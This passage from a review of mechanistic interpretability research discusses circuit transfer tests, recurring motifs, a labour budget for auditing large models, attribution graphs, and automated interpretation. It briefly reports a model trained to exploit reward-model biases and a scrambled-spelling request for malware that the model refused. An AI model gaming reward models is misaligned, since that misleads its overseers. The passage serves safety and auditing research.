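| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. The box task supplies three quarters of the pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. Some of its variants differ only in which object the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

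Two tasks can share a mechanism even if a circuit transfers in only one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. This would be expected if adding three numbers used all the components needed for adding two, plus a few more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Circuits transferred for every pair of repeated-sequence variants, so how a model continues a repeated sequence seems to depend little on the length of the pattern.

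Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before searching for a circuit. For the seven pairs, this put most examples of the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method finds clear differences but not subtle ones.

The indirect object task can involve different mechanisms even when the same head produces the answer. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which signals from earlier parts of the model made a head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or the second name in the sentence. One name mover head copied the answer in both groups.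 When the answer came second, earlier heads had marked it as the second item of a pair, and the name mover attended to it because of that mark. When the answer came first, the name mover relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so the details are tentative, but the signals clearly differed between the two groups.

In Pythia-160M, the circuits were grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. Franco and colleagues also gave a multilingual model the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same heads in all four languages, but some signals between those heads were specific to one language.

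A circuit can also change when the form of the prompt changes. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the GPT-2 circuit on variants of the original prompt, including some in which both names occur twice. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that in these tests the model reused the circuit's heads but added connections into them. A researcher who checked only the heads would have missed this change.

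### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues had five Pythia models copy the next word of a repeated sequence. They varied only how common the words were, with four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. To find each circuit, they went through the connections between the model's parts and discarded those that hardly affected the output. They ran this search three times on fresh examples for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

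Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so most of the differences between circuits came from rerunning the search. This small gap was still statistically reliable, and someone who looked only at the connections might have concluded that the model has special circuitry for rare words.

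To test this, Makou and colleagues began with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1b, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.51 on the band where they were found and by 0.49 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the original band. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a full circuit.

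To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers on prompts whose first token indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. This time, the search and transfer tests found a difference. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

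Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. All but the smallest model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 11 of 12, where the activations probably already contain the answer. If so, the result shows that the model stores answers in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it finds them in the same way.

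The results of Rai and colleagues and of Makou and colleagues are compatible, because a faithful circuit only has to be sufficient for the behaviour. For example, a model might have two interchangeable routes for copying a word, P and Q, and a third route, R, for adding numbers. One search on copying might return P and another Q. These circuits have nothing in common, but either works on any copying prompt. A search on a mixture of copying and adding might return P and R together, as one faithful circuit containing two mechanisms.

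Comparing lists of connections would mislead a researcher in both cases. But testing P on the prompts that produced Q would show that they are interchangeable, and testing P on sums would show that it can't add. Measured overlaps are similarly unhelpful. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the first and eighth objects had an overlap of 0.41, and the first-object circuit failed badly on the eighth object's questions. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different bands had an overlap of 0.37, but they averaged 86% accuracy on other bands and 88% on their own.

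Transfer tests may be misleading when circuits differ in size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this might have counted as a one-way transfer and suggested a difference in mechanism, but Makou and colleagues attribute it to the circuits for rarer words being larger. The circuits that Rai and colleagues compared all had the same share of the model's connections, so size doesn't explain their results. Still, the example is another reason to give more weight to their seven two-way failures than to their 86 one-way failures.

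The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections are left active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each part in a circuit, including those that the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Connections outside an incomplete circuit can therefore allow it to pass a transfer test.

### Telling reuse from general-purpose machinery

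To show that two tasks really share a mechanism, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that they merely depend on parts that every task needs. A reasonable test has three steps:

1. Find a circuit for each task, and run each one on the other task with only the selected connections intact.
2. Ablate the parts that both circuits contain, and measure the damage to several unrelated tasks as well. If those suffer just as much, the shared parts are general-purpose machinery.
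3. Make a shared part behave in one task as it does in the other, and check whether later parts respond as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Li and Subramani carried out the second step, and most of the shared parts they tested failed. The repair of the Colored Objects circuit is an example of the third step. Nobody has reported how much removing those inhibition and mover heads harms unrelated tasks, so the heads could still be general-purpose parts for choosing among alternatives. That would be useful to know, but it would make them a poor explanation of either task in particular.

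Parts that pass the second step may still do different things in the two tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models prompts that stated which arrows existed between three points, A, B and C. One instruction asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and another asked whether an arrow led directly from A to C. The arrows stayed the same, so any change in a head's behaviour came from the instruction.

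The researchers chose three heads in each model, slightly changed the output of one head at a time, and measured the effect downstream. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the first instruction to the second more than doubled the first head's effect on the third head and changed its effect on the second head from clearly negative to slightly positive.

Mohapatra and Bassett edited an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B so that the model answered about a different arrow from the one in the written instruction. The same heads then responded more to the new arrow. They also tried to predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one, using measurements from before and after the edit. In Gemma, predictions based on measurements from the matching condition had 54% less error than those based on an average of the two conditions. In Qwen, they had only 5% less error, so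 one description of how those two heads interact would have worked almost as well for both tasks.

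## How much work recurring circuits save in a large model

Some features, attention heads and processing steps recur, both within a language model and between models. How much work this saves depends on how many circuits a model has, what share of them follow a known pattern, and how long it takes to confirm that a circuit follows one. Nobody has measured these quantities for a large model, but made-up values are enough to work out which matter most.

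### An illustrative budget

Suppose a model has $N$ circuits, and $M$ motifs cover a share $q$ of them. Explaining something new takes $d$ hours, and checking that a circuit is an ordinary copy of a motif takes $c$ hours. The total is then

$$Md + qNc + (1-q)Nd$$

because researchers explain each motif once, check every copy, and explain everything else from scratch. Take a million circuits, 500 motifs and 90% coverage, with 100 hours for an explanation and 0.1 hours (six minutes) for a check:

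| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the motifs | 500 × 100 | 50,000 |
| Checking the copies | 900,000 × 0.1 | 90,000 |
| Explaining the rest | 100,000 × 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Total | | 10,140,000 |

Without motifs, the job would take 100 million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, motifs cut it from 50,000 person-years to about 5,000.

Almost 99% of the remaining hours go on the tenth of the circuits that no motif covers. Those 10 million hours would remain even if motifs cost nothing to explain or check, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of

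$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

which is 10 at 90% coverage. At 99% coverage, the total would be 1.15 million hours, an 87-fold saving. At 50%, motifs would only halve the work. The number of motifs hardly matters, since doubling it to 1,000 would add 0.5% to the total. Checking matters only if it is slow: at about 11 hours per copy, it would take as long as explaining all the uncovered circuits.

High coverage can also be an artefact of how researchers count circuits. Suppose motifs cover half of a model's 100 circuits, and a finer tool then splits each covered circuit into 12 near-copies. Coverage rises from 50% to 92%, and the largest possible saving rises from 2-fold to 13-fold. The 50 uncovered circuits still take as long to explain as before, so the hours of work remaining are a better guide than the percentage saved.

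A team short of time might only explain the motifs and check the copies. That would take 140,000 hours, or 70 person-years, and cover 90% of the circuits. If a dangerous behaviour depended on a single circuit, equally likely to be any of the million, the team would have a 10% chance of missing it. If the behaviour depended on ten such circuits, the team would have a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of covering all ten.

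Dangerous behaviour may also be more likely than other behaviour to depend on circuits that known motifs don't cover. Researchers find motifs by noticing what a model does often, and a dangerous behaviour that nobody has caught in testing is probably rare. The team could therefore analyse 90% of the circuits and learn very little about the risk it was worried about.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

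*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the Chinchilla study that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, was an early attempt to explain a circuit in a large model. The researchers studied how the 70-billion-weight model answers multiple-choice questions from a test of general knowledge. Chinchilla got 68% right when it had to give the letter of the answer, while a version with 7 billion weights got 26%, about the same as guessing. The researchers examined only how Chinchilla gets from the answer to the letter, not how it knows the answer.

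The 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks with the largest direct effects on the logits of A, B, C and D accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, out of 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks in the model. Patching those 45 components from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance.

The heads fell into four rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it, so one explanation covers several heads. But "single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter regardless of the answer, and most of the MLP blocks strongly favour one or two particular letters. Part of the mechanism is therefore more like a list of separate entries for different letters than a general rule.

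Lieberum and colleagues then tried to identify what information the correct-letter heads use. They could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and these dimensions seemed to encode an item's position in a list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance at stake, so the heads apparently also use the identity of the usual letters. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference, so a six-minute check with new punctuation would not have shown that the explanation was only partly right.

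The researchers called this kind of work "very labor intensive" and recommended automating it. They also left open whether other models answer such questions the same way.

### What attribution graphs explain

Attribution graphs have since reduced the time per explanation, although each graph covers only one prompt. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, while the models it hoped to study can reason over thousands of words.

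In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, replacing its MLP blocks with a substitute that had 30 million features. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

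The figure of a quarter casts doubt on the budget's assumption that 100 hours are always enough to explain a circuit, since more hours with the same tool might not have helped with many of the other prompts. It isn't an estimate of $q$, because the prompts weren't a random sample of the model's work, and explaining a prompt is different from recognising its circuits as copies of familiar ones.

The failures also follow a pattern, because the graphs freeze attention and so omit why a head attended where it did. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model picked 1945 from the list. Lieberum and colleagues had studied the same kind of question, and their older method of examining attention heads one at a time revealed more about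 this step. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since extended the graphs to show which features draw a head to which positions. This fills part of the gap, but several heads often share one job, so the resulting circuits usually aren't simple.

Other gaps come from activity that the replacement features fail to reproduce. The graphs represent this activity as "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained. When a user asked Claude for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The replacement features were trained on ordinary text, so they fit strange text badly, and people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange text.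 This is some evidence that the tenth of a model the features don't cover isn't a random sample of the whole.

Lindsey and colleagues think that in an audit their method would very likely miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

### From one prompt to a general account

Researchers can explain a million circuits one prompt at a time only if they can tell when two prompts use the same circuit. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons change a great deal from one example to the next, and features have a similar problem. *Circuit Tracing* describes twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and each "say 'during'" feature was active in only some of the contexts. This kind of splitting inflates both $N$ and $q$. Researchers currently deal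 with it by grouping related features by hand.

Some evidence suggests that a stable core of features recurs across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses graphs to trace what leads a simple classifier to detect a concept such as toxicity in a model's activations. Across 100 prompts, the graphs differed at the periphery, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. These core features could still be missing from most graphs. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, the core features would appear in only 6% to 21% of them.

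A more direct approach is to read the connections between features from the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The difficulty is the spurious connections that superposition creates, which can be strong even between features that are never active together. *Circuit Tracing* corrects for this by weighting each connection by how active its two features are together:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

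Here $V_{ij}$ is the raw connection from feature $i$ to feature $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts. A raw connection of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A raw connection of 0.5 becomes 1 if feature $i$ has an activation of 2 whenever feature $j$ is active.

The correction removes many meaningless connections, but also some important ones. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the correction reduces their connection to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a circuit for deciding whether to answer a question. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people such as Michael Jordan suppress them. When they do so wrongly, the model makes something up. A general map built from joint activity could leave out the connection that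 explains the mistake.

The approach has worked on a narrow subject. When researchers kept only the features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense, but they found the connections across the whole model hard to understand. It is also unclear how much of the original model such a map would describe. On prompts that an 18-layer test model got right without high confidence, its replacement predicted the same next token only half the time.

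### Carrying labels to a new model

The budget so far covers one model, and developers keep releasing new ones. If only the explanations of the 500 motifs carried over to the next model, researchers would save 50,000 of their 10.14 million hours, or 0.5%. If half of the one-off explanations carried over too, and each took six minutes to check, the total would fall to about 5.1 million hours. Universality would therefore save far more work on the one-off circuits than on the motifs.

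Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, have a cheap way to carry over feature labels. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary needed a trained encoder and decoder for each model. Kim, Mun and Han instead translate every model's activations into one common space, and train a single dictionary there:

1. They run four small models on the same text and record each one's activations halfway up its layers.
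2. They train a pair of linear maps, or adapters, for each model, one into the common space and one out of it. Two small networks, which all the models share, sit between the adapters and the space.
3. They freeze everything and train a dictionary of 32,768 features on the common space.
4. To add a new model, they train only its own pair of adapters.

Adding a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, required about 10,000 positions of text, and using more did not materially improve the results. With 32 features active at a time, OLMo had an overlap of about 0.6 with each earlier model on the same text, which corresponds to roughly 24 shared features. The overlap among the four original models was no higher.

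The borrowed dictionary describes OLMo less accurately than one made for it. When Kim and colleagues replaced OLMo's activations with the borrowed dictionary's reconstruction, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about a third, compared with about an eighth for a dictionary trained on OLMo alone. They report that the borrowed dictionary keeps 93.8% of the usefulness of OLMo's own, but they set the zero point of that scale at a model with its activations wiped out, which is very easy to beat.

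The researchers first tested whether a linear map could match each candidate model's activations to those of a Llama model. Of the nine candidates they list, four scored above 98% and five failed with scores below 5%, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Ognev and colleagues did fit a smaller Gemma model into their dictionary, so the failures may be due to the linear test as much as to the models. Still, a researcher would have had to test each model to know whether labels would carry over.

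A transferred tool can fail on one kind of text even in a model that passes a spot check. Kim and colleagues also applied to OLMo a tool built for a Qwen model that describes activations in words. They trained a classifier to identify from these descriptions which of nine kinds of text the model was processing. On OLMo, the classifier recognised eight kinds at least 86% of the time but recognised text from a test of positive and negative sentiment only 6% of the time, a failure that a spot check on any of the other eight would have missed.

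The method transfers the names of features at one depth in each model. It doesn't transfer the connections between features, so it reduces the work needed for some checks, but researchers still have to explain the circuits.

### Facts that a motif leaves out

Someone can recognise a lookup circuit without knowing what it looks up. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. There are 100 possible pairs of final digits, but researchers can predict every entry by ordinary addition, so they don't need to read them one by one.

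For state capitals, a recurring circuit saves only part of the work. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped its Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento", so the same steps work for another state. A researcher can explain those steps once, but must still find the capital the model has stored for each of the 50 states, because no rule predicts Sacramento from California. The graph for Dallas also contains a feedforward loop, since the Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through Texas, but recognising that motif doesn't help a researcher identify any of the capitals.

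Spending one minute reading each of the 30 million features in the replacement model would take 500,000 hours, more than three times the 140,000 hours budgeted for explaining and checking everything the motifs cover. Most of those features would represent harmless facts that a safety researcher could skip if there were a reliable way to identify them.

Sometimes a researcher most needs to know the specific items a model has learned. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One group of features represented these biases and was active in every conversation. It helped make the model add a rhyme about its own poem or urge people to call the emergency services after a question about law schools. Suppressing the group cut the probability of the extra rhyme from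 about 48% to 12%. A researcher who knew only that the model had a list of biases to exploit wouldn't have known which biases were on it.

The same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The bias features contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But stronger routes to "chocolate" ran through ordinary features for recipes and herbs instead. Treating the answer as another instance of the general circuit would therefore miss its main cause.

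### Models built to have simpler circuits

Motifs reduce the number of explanations needed. Researchers can also save work by making each explanation quicker, for example by training models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

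One circuit determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It needs 12 parts and 9 connections. An early MLP block produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quotation mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

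Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The model calculates how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and long lists did cause errors. They also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

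Gao and colleagues think it plausible that the same motifs form in sparse and ordinary models of every size. If so, a sparse model could show what to look for in a large one. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is text or a set, gives some support because it works much like an induction circuit in an ordinary transformer. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines its value, and a later head finds that place by matching the name.

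Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they explained in full. If eight hours were typical, the illustrative budget would fall from 10.14 million hours to about 894,000, because the saving applies to the uncovered circuits as well. But they chose those three tasks because the tasks looked simple, and they expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

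They therefore also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the sparse and ordinary models. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

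A newer study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tries to avoid tasks altogether. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. This could help explain the parts of a model that the tested tasks don't cover, because a researcher could start from any weight instead of a behaviour already chosen for testing. The same weight can still do different things in different circuits, so explaining it on its own doesn't fully explain its role.

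### Having AI systems do the interpreting

AI systems could do much of the explaining and checking. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping of features, which can take a researcher one or two hours per graph by hand. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five pieces of text that activate it. The model then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups that aren't useful. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

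On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were at least about as easy to recognise from their descriptions as the human ones, though another language model did the judging. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the system found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture how the model adds. *ADAG* (2026) automates the tracing as well, and groups neurons by what influences them and what they influence. It was also tested on the state capitals circuit, one of the best understood in language models, so neither study provides much evidence about unfamiliar circuits.

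Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting, and found two of those worth reporting. In one, the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river. People reviewed only ten graphs, so nobody knows what the other 990 contained.

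At 60 cents each, a million graphs would cost $600,000, far less than 10 million hours of skilled work. If an AI system could explain a circuit as cheaply as it could check one, recognising motifs would save it nothing. Motifs might still help human reviewers, whose time would remain expensive. If people reviewed one in every hundred of the million graphs, at two hours each, they would spend 20,000 hours, and they could get through familiar patterns much faster than new ones.

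It is harder to know whether the explanations are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that designs its own experiments on each part of a circuit. On six circuits from published papers, including the one for indirect objects, its explanations came fairly close to those of human experts. But it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and no chance to experiment. The paper also reports signs that the model had memorised at least one of the published papers and could guess other answers from superficial clues. Newer models would probably write better explanations, but they may also have memorised more papers.

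The human explanations weren't fully reliable either. Tigges and colleagues had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A quick check on the original task would have counted this head as a copy of a familiar motif, though the label would often have been wrong elsewhere. Haklay and colleagues propose judging descriptions by whether parts with the same description are interchangeable in the model. This would suit motifs well because it tests whether two copies do the same job, without needing a human answer for comparison.

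Olah accepts that automation may be necessary, but would prefer people to do the analysis if they can. He worries about relying on one AI system to audit another when nobody has established that the auditor is trustworthy. He suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. Machines would then do most of the explaining, and people would decide which of a million circuits are important enough to check, then check them.
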